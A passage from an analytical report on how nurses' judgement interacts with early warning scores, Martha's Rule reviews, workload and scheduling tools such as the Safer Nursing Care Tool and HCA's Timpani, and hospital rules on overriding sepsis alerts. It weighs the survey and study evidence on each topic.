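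Nurses can strengthen a call by naming what they have noticed. Douw and colleagues found that the more of the nine worry indicators a patient showed, the more likely an unexpected death or unplanned transfer became.

### Martha's Rule

A right to call for help achieves little if nobody responds. Martha Mills, aged 13, died in 2021 after developing sepsis in an English hospital where staff had not acted on her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if she had been moved to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes the programme that followed. Staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Patients, families and staff can all call for a rapid review by a different team if they think nobody is responding to their concerns.

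Martha's Rule lets a nurse seek a review from another clinician when a physician is reassured by a low score. The programme's core standards, in NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, require that the reviewing clinician not be directly responsible for the patient's continuing care. The standard NHS contract requires hospital trusts to have all three parts of the programme in place by 31 March 2027.

The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper reports in *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) that hospitals received 19,177 calls from September 2024 to July 2026, of which 5,660 (30%) concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care, and 2,683 to another change in treatment.

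Families made 72% of the calls, but staff's calls were much more likely to concern deterioration. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the breakdown up to that month:

| Caller | Calls | Share concerning acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff are trained and can see the chart, which may explain much of the difference. They can also raise lesser problems in other ways, whereas a family may call because nobody has explained a delay.

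From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether the patient's latest early warning score would have triggered escalation by itself. They had a score from before the call in 2,255 of the deterioration cases, and in 1,816 of these (81%) it was too low to do so.

| Result of the review | Score too low to trigger escalation (1,816) | Score high enough (439) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of care | 14% | 21% |
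| Other change in treatment | 55% | 62% |
| Advice only | 31% | 18% |

NHS England concludes that the programme finds patients who need treatment but whom a score would not have identified. The table partly supports this, since 1,248 reviews of patients with low scores led to some change in care. But it doesn't show that scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients, because most patients with high scores get help through the usual route and never need a Martha's Rule call. Low scores are therefore bound to be common among the patients who do need one, and some of those scores might also have risen an hour later. A change in treatment shows that the reviewer thought something needed doing, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the patient would otherwise have come to harm. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare ways of escalating care.

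The 439 patients with high scores should already have received help because of those scores, yet someone still felt the need to call. A second route to help is therefore useful even when nurse and score agree.

Calls also depend on someone being willing and able to speak up. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that an interim evaluation of three hospital trusts found barriers for isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who have difficulty with the language. The evaluation was announced in *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes. For a confused patient with no visitors, the nurse may be the only person who can make the call.

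### Could worry overload the teams?

Hospitals that let worry trigger a review also need to consider the staff who carry it out. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care outreach nurse describes a hospital service that had worked on the same principle for six years. It used to get five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried that a patient was getting worse. Publicity for Martha's Rule has since brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse supports the scheme but wants clearer expectations and somewhere else to send those calls.

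National figures suggest that the nurse is describing a real trend. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule in first 16 months* (2026) reports that 3,457 of 10,119 calls (34%) up to December 2025 concerned deterioration. Subtracting these figures from the totals to July 2026 leaves 9,058 later calls, of which about 24% concerned deterioration.

Martha's mother, Merope Mills, said in March 2026 that the process "is not being overused", and the volume of calls is still low. The record month, July 2026, had 1,678 calls, according to LBC's *Martha's Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*. That is about eight calls for each of the 221 hospital sites, within the range the outreach nurse's service used to handle, and roughly one call for every 900 of England's approximately 1.5 million monthly hospital admissions. A pilot in seven trusts' emergency departments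 received only 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026).

However, a few sites may be much busier than the average, and the number of calls doesn't show how long each one takes. A difficult conversation about a complaint could take an outreach nurse longer than a quick look at a sick patient. The National Institute for Health and Care Research plans to fund a larger evaluation that will cover staffing and resources.

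Many of the calls that don't concern deterioration still deserve an answer. Up to March 2026, 37% of them raised another clinical concern, such as a late medicine or a delayed investigation, and another 37% were about communication. Sending these to someone other than the critical care team would reduce that team's workload without discouraging people from calling when they think a patient is getting worse.

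The cost rule can also help a stretched team decide which reviews to cut first. When the team is busy, a needless review may delay help for another patient, so C rises and r falls. In the independent example, reviews prompted only by an alert stop being worthwhile once r drops below about 15.5, and those prompted only by worry once it drops below about 11. Dropping the alert-only reviews would save 99 of the 158 reviews but leave 6 of the 20 deteriorating patients without one. It would be safer for the bedside nurse to check those patients first and call the team if anything looks wrong. On a ward where the score is more accurate than the nurses, the order could be reversed, so each hospital needs to measure the accuracy of both before deciding which calls to screen.

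## Workload tools and the charge nurse's judgement in staffing decisions

A nurse who is worried about a patient can ask someone to come and look, which often settles the matter within minutes. A charge nurse who thinks tomorrow's shift is understaffed has no such check and has to persuade a manager that her ward needs a nurse more than another ward does. The manager can often compare the charge nurse's professional judgement, which is her estimate of how many staff the ward needs, with a number from a workload tool.

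### Turning patients into staff numbers

In England that number usually comes from the Safer Nursing Care Tool. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements*, put its use at 80% of acute hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). The tool estimates a ward's establishment, the number of registered nurses and nursing assistants the hospital should employ there. It works in four steps:

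1. At least once a day, a nurse places every patient in one of five groups, according to acuity and how much help the patient needs.
2. Each group has a multiplier, which is the number of full-time staff the ward must employ for each such patient. The multipliers come from observations of 40,000 episodes of care and include an allowance for holidays, study and sickness.
3. The nurse multiplies the number of patients in each group by its multiplier and adds up the results.
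4. The hospital repeats this for at least 20 days and takes the average.

The table works through one day on an invented 25-bed ward. The multipliers are also invented.

| Group | Patients | Multiplier | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least care) | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.8 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 (most care) | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | | **41.0** |

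Forty-one people are never on the ward at once. Griffiths and colleagues convert an establishment into daily hours by assuming a 37.5-hour week and removing the tool's 22% allowance for absence:

41.0 × 37.5 ÷ 1.22 ÷ 7 = 180 hours a day, or 7.2 hours per patient

This matches the average requirement they found on real wards. Registered nurses supplied about 56% of nursing hours in their study, which would be 101 of the 180 hours here. With 12-hour shifts, the ward would have about four registered nurses at a time, each with about six patients.

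The average is an imprecise estimate. With 20 days of data, its margin of error was 4.1% of the establishment on a typical ward, or 1.7 of the 41 staff in the example, and 13.5% on the most variable ward. The estimate was accurate to within one full-time person on only 27 of 86 wards with 20 days of data, and on 56 with 40 days.

Staffing a ward for its average demand can leave many shifts short, even when the average is exact, because about half of all days need more staff than that. *Professional Judgement Framework* (Saville, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) cites a computer simulation of four hospitals in which each ward was staffed this way. Even after managers had moved nurses between wards and hired from a limited pool of temporary staff, 32% of patient shifts were more than 15% short.

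### Testing the tool against nurses' judgement

Griffiths and colleagues were the first to evaluate the tool independently, using a year of data from 81 medical and surgical wards in four NHS hospital trusts. At least twice a day, the charge nurse recorded how many patients were in each group and answered three yes-or-no questions about the last shift: whether there were enough nursing staff to provide quality care, whether staff left necessary care undone because there were too few of them, and whether they missed breaks for the same reason.

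The researchers calculated each ward's daily shortfall by subtracting the hours staff had worked, as recorded in the electronic roster, from the hours the tool required. They compared these shortfalls with the charge nurses' answers on 22,364 ward-days. On average, charge nurses reported enough staff on 78% of shifts, but this ranged from 24% on one ward to 100% on another. They reported care left undone on 5% of shifts.

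For each hour of registered nurse time per patient-day below the requirement, the odds of reporting enough staff were 11% lower, the odds of reporting care left undone were 14% higher and the odds of reporting missed breaks were 12% higher. A shortfall of nursing assistants was associated with similar differences.

So the tool measures something nurses recognise as workload, but the link is weaker than these percentages suggest. On the 25-bed ward, a shortfall of one hour per patient-day adds up to 25 hours a day, or roughly one registered nurse missing from each of the two shifts. An 11% fall in the odds lowers a 78% chance of a "yes" to the question about having enough staff only to about 76%. The chance of care left undone rises from 5% to 5.7%.

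Few charge nurses would expect losing one in four registered nurses to matter so little. Busy staff made the ratings, and Griffiths and colleagues point out that errors in them would hide part of the true effect. Staff could also answer only yes or no, so the ratings don't separate slightly stretched shifts from severely stretched ones. Nurses on a ward that is always short-staffed may also come to see that as normal.

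The researchers also checked whether adding staff made less difference to nurses' answers once a ward had reached the tool's recommended level, as it should if that level were enough. The answers kept improving at about the same rate above the recommended level as below it, so the study provides no evidence that this level is optimal.

Griffiths and colleagues used professional judgement as the standard because they had found no evidence that any tool measures staffing needs more accurately. A tool tested this way can at best agree with nurses, so the test can't show that it is more accurate than they are. The same charge nurses also supplied both the ratings and the answers. The studies comparing nurses' worry with early warning scores checked both against whether patients later deteriorated, but this study had no comparable independent check on staffing needs.

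### What the tool leaves out

Some wards, most clearly surgical ones, seemed to need more staff than their patients' ratings implied. At the same shortfall, the odds of reporting enough staff were 46% lower on surgical wards than on medical or mixed ones, which would lower a 78% chance to about 66%. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that surgical patients create work away from the bedside, such as arranging transport and escorting them around the hospital.

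Extra work probably explains only part of this difference. By the study's figures, the difference is as large as the effect of losing about five hours of registered nurse time per patient-day, which is more than the example ward requires in total. Nurses on surgical wards may also have a stricter idea of what counts as enough staff, or the study may have underestimated the effect of a shortfall.

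The evidence on patient turnover and single rooms is weaker. Each admission and discharge takes nursing time, and a nurse can't watch several patients at once if they are behind separate doors. Nurses on wards with many single rooms or high turnover reported more care left undone, but chance could explain the results. Other research has linked both to heavier workloads. Turnover is more likely to be a problem because it varies so much. Saville and colleagues report that the busiest of the 81 wards had 29 times as many admissions and discharges per hour of care as the quietest.

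Wards at a specialist cancer hospital had 50% more nursing hours than the tool required. A finance director might see this as waste, while a nurse might reply that the tool wasn't built for patients who need infusions all day. The tool's output doesn't show which of them is right. A second tool might not settle the question either, because different tools can give very different results for the same patients. Griffiths and colleagues cite one new system that called for twice as many staff on low-acuity wards as the system it replaced.

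They conclude that measurement can supplement professional judgement but can't replace it. The circularity of their test was bound to favour judgement to some extent, but the conclusion also rests on findings the circularity doesn't affect, such as the wide margins of error on some wards.

### Tool, judgement and outcomes in England

English guidance requires hospitals to combine a workload tool's estimate with professional judgement and to check both against what happens to patients. NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the NHS, finds that no single ratio of nurses to patients suits every ward. Senior nurses on the ward work out the average nursing hours each patient needs, using a tool if they wish, and add time for patient turnover, ward layout and duties away from the bedside. The chief nurse approves the result, and the hospital's board reviews it at least twice a year.

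On the day, the charge nurse decides whether the available staff can meet the needs of the patients actually on the ward. NICE also lists "red flags" that require an immediate response from the charge nurse, which may mean bringing in more staff. They include a missed medicine, a delay of more than 30 minutes in giving pain relief, and vital signs not taken as planned. Another red flag is a shortfall in registered nurse time of more than 8 hours or 25% of the time required for the shift, whichever is reached first. On the example ward, one registered nurse calling in sick for a 12-hour shift would be enough to raise this flag.

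Over longer periods, managers compare each ward's falls, pressure ulcers and medication errors with its own earlier results. NICE sets no minimum ratio, but it wants managers to look closely at any ward where each registered nurse has more than eight patients during the day, because there is evidence of greater harm above that level.

This division of labour makes sense because a tool weighs patients in the same way every day, which suits it to setting an establishment for the next six months. The charge nurse knows, for example, that two confused patients tried to climb out of bed last night, which matters more for this evening's staffing. Hospitals increasingly use the Safer Nursing Care Tool to set daily staffing too, although its designers meant it for establishments, so its number conflicts with the charge nurse's judgement far more often.

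When a workload tool's figure conflicts with an experienced charge nurse's judgement, a manager preparing a budget may trust the figure more because the judgement can look subjective. Griffiths and colleagues warn that an apparently objective measure easily takes priority even when it is very uncertain.

The Professional Judgement Framework is an attempt to correct this imbalance. Saville and colleagues wrote it partly for experienced nurses who want help to "articulate intuitive judgements". It sets out a cycle for reviewing a ward's staffing, in which nurses measure acuity, review the data, compare the ward with similar ones, reflect on the evidence, justify a decision and then monitor the results until the next measurement. The framework also has prompts that can turn a hunch into something a manager can check. The remarks in the left column are invented.

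| What a charge nurse might say | What the framework prompts her to check |
|---|---|
| "We never stop admitting people" | Turnover and length of stay, compared with similar wards |
| "I can't see half my patients" | The layout and the share of single rooms |
| "Someone is always off" | Whether absence exceeds the tool's 22% allowance |
| "I'm the only one tonight who can do that" | How many staff have the skill (about 40% need it if every shift must include one of them) |
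| "Half the team is new" | The mix of experience, and who will support the newer staff |

Some of these reasons can be converted directly into numbers. The example ward needs 33.6 full-time staff before the allowance for absence. If its records justify an allowance of 25% instead of 22%, the establishment rises from 41 to 42. The nurse can also itemise the work on a short shift using NICE's list of nursing activities, which gives rough times. For instance, four escorts of 45 minutes each take three hours of nursing time. There is no such conversion for single rooms, so the nurse still has to argue for a figure.

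Worry alone can justify a quick bedside review, but it is reasonable to ask for reasons before adding a post, because a post costs a salary every year and the hospital has months to examine the case for it. A weakness of the framework is that nearly all its specific prompts would lead a nurse to conclude that the tool's figure is too low rather than too high. Grove and Meehl's warning about experts who see too many exceptions applies here, since nurses on almost any ward can find something unusual about it. None of the studies that Saville and colleagues cite tested whether wards that use the framework end up better staffed.

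Numbers can also help nurses, if nurses understand them. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, Michael Kennedy, an intensive care nurse in San Diego and a union member, describes a system that gave each patient a score with no upper limit and no clear meaning. Nurses could no longer use a score to show that a patient was too ill to share a nurse with others. They also had nothing specific to dispute, whereas a charge nurse can challenge the Safer Nursing Care Tool by disputing which group a patient belongs in.

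### HCA's Timpani

The Safer Nursing Care Tool estimates how many staff a ward needs but doesn't choose who will work. Timpani, a platform that the US hospital company HCA Healthcare built with the data company Palantir, also draws up the schedule. *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a profile for each nurse that lists the roles they can fill and the shifts they prefer. The software combines these profiles with a forecast of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviews.

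HCA presents the platform as a way to get the right mix of nurses as well as the right number. According to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), nurses told the company that experience and licence type should come first when staffing a unit. The software runs millions of scenarios to find a schedule that balances these priorities with staff preferences and scheduling rules. HCA reports that nurses got the days off they asked for 98% of the time.

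Timpani started at nine sites in 2023. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* later reported it in nearly 80 hospitals. By November 2026, more than 130 of HCA's hospitals were using it, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

HCA measures success mainly by managers' time. Becker's Hospital Review reports that making a schedule used to take 10 to 20 hours a month and now takes one. Schlosser, in *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, gives 2 to 3 hours per scheduling cycle for what appears to be the same tool. Either would be a real saving, and nurse managers can spend the extra time on the ward, but neither figure measures whether the shifts have enough nurses.

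Many of the nurses who have spoken publicly about the staffing software Timpani believe it recommends too few staff. In August 2026 Rebecca Speas, who works on a cardiac unit at Mission Hospital in North Carolina, told Cardinal & Pine that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew". In December, nurses from HCA hospitals protested in Tampa. One of them, the emergency nurse Amanda Hollingshead, said in WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) that her department has started the day with fewer staff since Timpani arrived. She said the software also creates partial shifts for agency nurses, which tend to fall at quiet times and leave gaps at busy ones, and that tests, medicines and assessments now come later. A survey by the nurses' union also reported understaffed shifts and a poor mix of skills.

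*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, draws on eight focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60. El Financiero reports that some of these nurses said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row and ignored their requests for days off. They said it once left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. All the nurses belonged to the union National Nurses United, and Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common such experiences are. HCA responded that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect.

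HCA is right that 16 volunteers can't show how often something happens. But its own figures come from the company that built the software, and they don't contradict the complaints. If 7,000 nurses each asked for two days off a month and got them 98% of the time, there would still be 280 refusals every month.

The two sides also disagree about who makes staffing decisions. National Nurses United says that Timpani removes local managers from them, while HCA says it helps nurse leaders, who keep the final say. Chesaney Leach, a director at one of HCA's Tennessee hospitals, responded to early worries about machine errors by promising to check the schedules herself. Both descriptions could be accurate, even at the same hospital. A manager may review every schedule and still be unable to fill an understaffed shift because there is no spare nurse or no money to pay for one.

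An understaffed shift doesn't prove that the software is at fault. The forecast may have been too low, or the hospital may have set its target for nursing hours too low and the software met it exactly. There may also have been too few nurses to schedule, no matter who drew up the plan. Only the first is a prediction error, though nurses on the ward would experience the same bad night in each case.

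### Accepting or rejecting one assignment at a time

UCSF Health's infusion centres in San Francisco use software for a narrower task. Patients at these outpatient clinics receive drugs such as chemotherapy through a drip, and most want to come in the middle of the day. UCSF has used software called iQueue for about ten years to spread appointments out. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* describes a feature UCSF added about two years ago, after staff complained that some nurses had heavier workloads than others.

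The charge nurse can ask the software to assign all the day's patients to nurses, or just to suggest who should take the next one. She accepts or rejects the suggestion. Marisa Quinn, the director of nursing for infusion services, says the feature has reduced burnout and made nurses more satisfied, but adds that leaders had to win and keep nurses' trust in it.

Under this arrangement the charge nurse judges a small, concrete proposal about people she can see. If she knows that a nurse has just had a difficult hour with a distressed patient, she can send the next patient to someone else. She also learns by the end of the day whether the assignment worked, which gives her the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. A manager who reviews a month's schedule weeks in advance has much less information.

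The UCSF tool's task is also easier, because it divides patients among nurses who are already at work and doesn't determine how many nurses there should be. An uneven assignment is unfair to a nurse and perhaps risky for a patient, but the hospital can correct it at almost no cost. Giving HCA's charge nurses a button to reject an understaffed shift would achieve little unless the hospital also had another nurse to send.

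### Why staffing is harder to settle than escalation

When a nurse's judgement of a patient differs from an early warning score, the next day or so usually provides some evidence of which was right. Staffing decisions rarely produce such evidence. Most understaffed shifts end without a disaster, and patients sometimes die on well-staffed ones. Nurses also hide shortages by working through their breaks, so the care gets done and the shift looks adequately staffed in the record.

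Nobody could find the answer from one ward's results alone. A researcher would need about 18,000 shifts at each staffing level to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a rise from 5% to 5.7% in the share of shifts with care left undone. A ward with two shifts a day would take 50 years to supply enough shifts to compare two levels. A charge nurse sees within hours whether the team is coping, but she gets almost no feedback on whether one more nurse would have prevented a fall or a death.

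Cost is another complication. With an early warning score, the hospital weighs costs separately when it chooses a threshold, but scheduling software may forecast needs and weigh costs at once. Suppose H is the harm from being one nurse short, W is a nurse's wages for the shift, both in money, and q is the chance that the shift will need the extra nurse. Adding the nurse is worthwhile on average when:

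q × H > W, or q > W ÷ H

Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance that a shift will need at least five registered nurses, a 25% chance that it will need six, 8% for seven and 2% for eight. The same forecast then leads to different schedules:

| Harm compared with wages (H ÷ W) | Add a nurse if the chance of needing one is above | Nurses scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 6 |
| 20 | 5% | 7 |

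A charge nurse may want seven nurses on a shift when a system schedules five, even if both start from the same estimate of what the patients need. The disagreement is then about how much to spend to avoid a short-staffed shift, and more accurate forecasts won't resolve it. HCA's descriptions of Timpani list its inputs but don't explain how it weighs wages against short staffing.

Some staffing software is openly intended to save money. Columbia Business School describes a model for emergency departments, developed with Hackensack University Medical Center, that reduced the use of travel nurses and last-minute extra staff. Using fewer temporary staff need not harm patients. Saville and colleagues cite research that found a higher risk of death on days with many temporary staff, although wards often call in temporary staff because they are already struggling.

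Nurses also have an interest in the answer, because more staff means a lighter workload and more jobs. A charge nurse who knows that her ratings determine next year's establishment has a reason to place a borderline patient in the higher group. The protests against Timpani also coincided with contract negotiations. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that the union represents nurses at 20 HCA facilities, 18 of which were starting to bargain. The hospital has a financial interest too, since nursing is its largest variable cost and HCA is a for-profit company.

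These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but not to dismiss them. Nurses' interests also overlap with patients' interests more than budget interests do, since a nurse who can't finish the work leaves patients without care. But each charge nurse sees only her own ward. A needless bedside review takes minutes, while a nurse sent to every ward whose charge nurse felt short-staffed would spend a whole shift away from a ward that might need the help more. NICE therefore tells hospitals not to solve one ward's shortage by leaving another ward short.

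### What evidence on patient harm can decide

Research from outside the dispute can settle some of it. Griffiths and colleagues cite many studies that link higher registered nurse staffing to fewer deaths, shorter stays and less missed care. Most of these studies are observational, so other differences between well-staffed and badly staffed wards could explain part of the link. Still, the direction of the link is consistent enough that a hospital planning to cut registered nurses should have to show that the cut is safe, whatever its software recommends. The research also counts against replacing those nurses with assistants, who make their own contribution to safety but need registered nurses to supervise them.

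The same research gives reason to doubt that the staffing level a tool recommends is enough. A separate study of English wards found that the risk of death rose when registered nurse staffing fell below the tool's figure and continued to drop as staffing rose above it. Studies of RAFAELA, a workload system common in northern Europe, also linked staffing above its "optimal" level to lower mortality.

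But because every added nurse brings further benefit, the studies can't establish that the example ward needs 41 staff rather than 44. Someone has to decide how much a small reduction in risk is worth compared with other uses of the money, and people who are openly accountable should make that decision rather than leave it to a setting in a scheduling program.

The argument about Timpani would be much easier to settle with evidence, because the union's central claim is first about nursing hours and only then about harm. HCA introduced the software in waves, so an independent researcher with access to the payroll and patient records could compare registered nurse hours per patient-day at the early and late hospitals, before and after each wave, allowing for changes in how ill the patients were. If hours fell when Timpani arrived, the nurses would be right that it came with thinner staffing.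 If they didn't, the researcher could check whether the hours had moved to the wrong times of day, as Hollingshead described, or to less experienced nurses. With more than 130 hospitals, the records might also include enough falls, missed medicines and deaths to show effects too small to detect on a single ward.

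## Who is allowed to override, and who bears the blame

Hospitals usually describe their software's output as advice that staff are free to reject. Rejecting it can still be hard, as a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, found in a dispute over a sepsis alert.

Adam Hart, who has worked there for 14 years, told Scientific American that a few years ago he was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to follow the protocol, which was to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

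Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing. He warned that she might not be able to get rid of the extra fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

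Each step leading to the charge nurse's order made some sense. The software flagged a patient as possibly having sepsis. The protocol called for fluids after such a flag, because they help many septic patients with low blood pressure and delay is dangerous. The charge nurse then told a nurse to follow the protocol for this patient. Nobody considered the patient's kidneys until Hart examined her.

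The alert may have been right, since the published account does not establish whether the woman had sepsis. Even if she did, too much fluid can harm a septic patient with failing kidneys. Hart was overriding the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, but not necessarily the prediction. The dispute was between two nurses, one of whom sided with the software, so a rule letting nurses override AI would not have settled it.

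The story depends on Hart's account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, cites one news report and gives no date for the incident and no known developer. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, but that AI is one of many tools that support, rather than replace, its staff's judgement.

### Permission on paper and on the ward

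Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who criticised the BioButton, had a similar conflict over a sepsis alert. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the account she gave to the Wall Street Journal. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because it ignored her patient's leukaemia. She said she needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol directed, and the test came back negative.

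UC Davis replied that such protocols are recommended but not required. It said nurses should use their clinical judgement and contact the physician if an alert makes no sense for their patient. It also said nurses don't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts could be accurate. A nurse who has to phone a physician before departing from a recommendation may reasonably experience the recommendation as a rule, and she can't be sure in advance what her managers will consider blatant.

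But Beebe's case for overriding was weaker than Hart's. Most sepsis alerts are false, so a negative test doesn't show that testing was a mistake. Leukaemia can explain some abnormal results, but it also makes serious infection more likely. Drawing blood carries a small risk of infection and costs some money, while a large volume of fluid can quickly harm a patient whose kidneys can't remove it.

Surveys of nurses suggest that many hospitals make overriding difficult. Becker's Hospital Review reports an early survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union. About a quarter said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of these, 17% (only about 43 nurses) said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it.

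National Nurses United's larger survey ran from January to March 2024 and drew more than 2,300 responses from members. Of those who responded, 60% said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half said their employer used software to work out patients' acuity from the record, and 69% of those nurses said the result didn't match their own assessment. Among nurses whose hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their judgement.

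Nurses counted in that last figure may still be free to act against a score they can't change, and there are good reasons not to let staff edit a calculated number. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* misses this distinction in another of the survey's results, reporting that 29% of nurses couldn't override AI. The union's own release says that 29% of nurses in facilities where devices record images and sound couldn't change software-generated assessments, such as pain scores. The 69% figure doesn't show whether the nurses or the software judged acuity better.

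National Nurses United was campaigning against hospitals' use of AI and for more nursing staff, and it used the survey results to call for an immediate pause in introducing AI. About 1% of its members responded, and nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that these problems exist but poor evidence of how common they are.

A more recent survey asked about overriding directly. Black Book Research, a market research firm that covers health care technology, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, only 38% felt safe overriding AI. The nurses also described what happens after they depart from what the software expects:

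| Experience | Share of nurses |
|---|---|
| Spend more time explaining decisions to managers or to quality, IT or compliance staff | 58% |
| Write extra documentation to explain exceptions | 57% |
| Say managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context | 56% |
| Changed when they chart or the order of care to avoid negative flags | 52% |
| Say data from AI is used in performance reviews or coaching | 51% |

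If following an alert takes one click and overriding it takes a written explanation and a talk with a manager, a tired nurse has a reason to follow it that is unrelated to the patient. Any resulting changes in how nurses chart could also distort CONCERN's scores.

Even if the sample of 202 were perfectly random, the true value of the 38% figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 45%. The figure covers every kind of AI the nurses used, including staffing and documentation tools, and only two-thirds of them used predictive risk alerts. Black Book also has a commercial interest in findings that attract hospitals and technology companies. But it has no stake in union negotiations, and its results point in the same direction as the union's.

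Nurses outside hospital wards also worry about monitoring. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), those who advise patients by phone complain that surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality.

### Blame after the event

A nurse can get into trouble whether she follows an alert or overrides it, but the risks to her are unequal.

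| | Patient is deteriorating | Patient is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows the alert | The patient gets help and nobody questions her | The patient gets needless care, and she may have to explain any harm it does |
| Nurse overrides the alert | Help may come late, and the record shows when the alert arrived | The patient avoids needless care, and usually nobody notices |

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patient-shifts, a nurse who overrode all 110 alerts would be right 98 times. Any investigation would concern one of the other 12, so fear of blame can lead nurses to follow alerts they don't believe.

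Nobody has clearly settled how to divide the blame among the nurse, the hospital and the developer. HIT Consultant's report on an American Nurses Association think tank calls the division "dangerously ambiguous" and warns that nurses could put their licences at risk. This is a professional body's concern, reported in the trade press, not a legal finding. The 118 nurse managers surveyed for Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026) share some of that concern. They were open to AI that helps with charting, but only if it doesn't shift legal risk to bedside staff.

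Nurses have little room under professional ethics to blame the software. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites the International Council of Nurses, which holds nurses personally responsible for ethical practice. The researchers also looked for studies of what happens after an AI error, but none of the 28 reports in their review had examined who was held accountable or how anyone put things right. The review concentrated on AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal, so it could have missed studies of ordinary risk scores. Still, the surveys measure nurses' fear of discipline, and there is little evidence of how often hospitals discipline anyone for an override.

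### Who should have the last word

In its bill of rights, National Nurses United claims a right for nurses to override AI decisions "within their scope of practice". Hart's scope of practice allowed him to refuse to give the fluids, but not to prescribe dopamine instead. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, notes that the union accepts that AI could help its members, but has opposed hospitals' use of AI earlier and more forcefully than most US unions.

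The American Nurses Association's think tank went further and wanted nurses to have final authority over all care decisions. Taken literally, this would put nurses above physicians on decisions such as which drug to prescribe. It could also expose nurses to more blame, since whoever has the final say is the obvious person to hold responsible. The think tank partly recognised this problem, because it also considered opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability.

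Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, is more hopeful about alerts. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he worries that companies design tools without nurses and then hand them over as an extra burden. But he is excited about sepsis models, which can connect a slowly rising heart rate with an old wound infection the patient forgot to mention. A nurse who doesn't know about the infection could easily dismiss such an alert as a mistake.

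Hospitals agree in principle that people should decide. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams and that it rigorously tests its monitoring tools. This is consistent with the Kaiser policy Elven Mitchell complained about, because a hospital can require a nurse to evaluate every alert and still leave treatment decisions to her and the physician. The American Hospital Association declined to comment to Healthcare Brew on nurses' AI clauses.

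Developers tend to talk more about accuracy and usefulness than about who may override their tools. Epic told Scientific American that studies had found better outcomes with its sepsis model and that a newer version performs better. Patricia Dykes, who helped develop CONCERN, told the Wall Street Journal that early warning tools can increase nurses' autonomy. That is plausible when a red icon helps a nurse get a physician to come, but less so when she is worried about a patient whose icon is green.

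Nearly everyone accepts that a person should make the decision. They disagree about what a nurse must do to override the software, and whether her employer will protect her if she is wrong.

### What New York's nurses won

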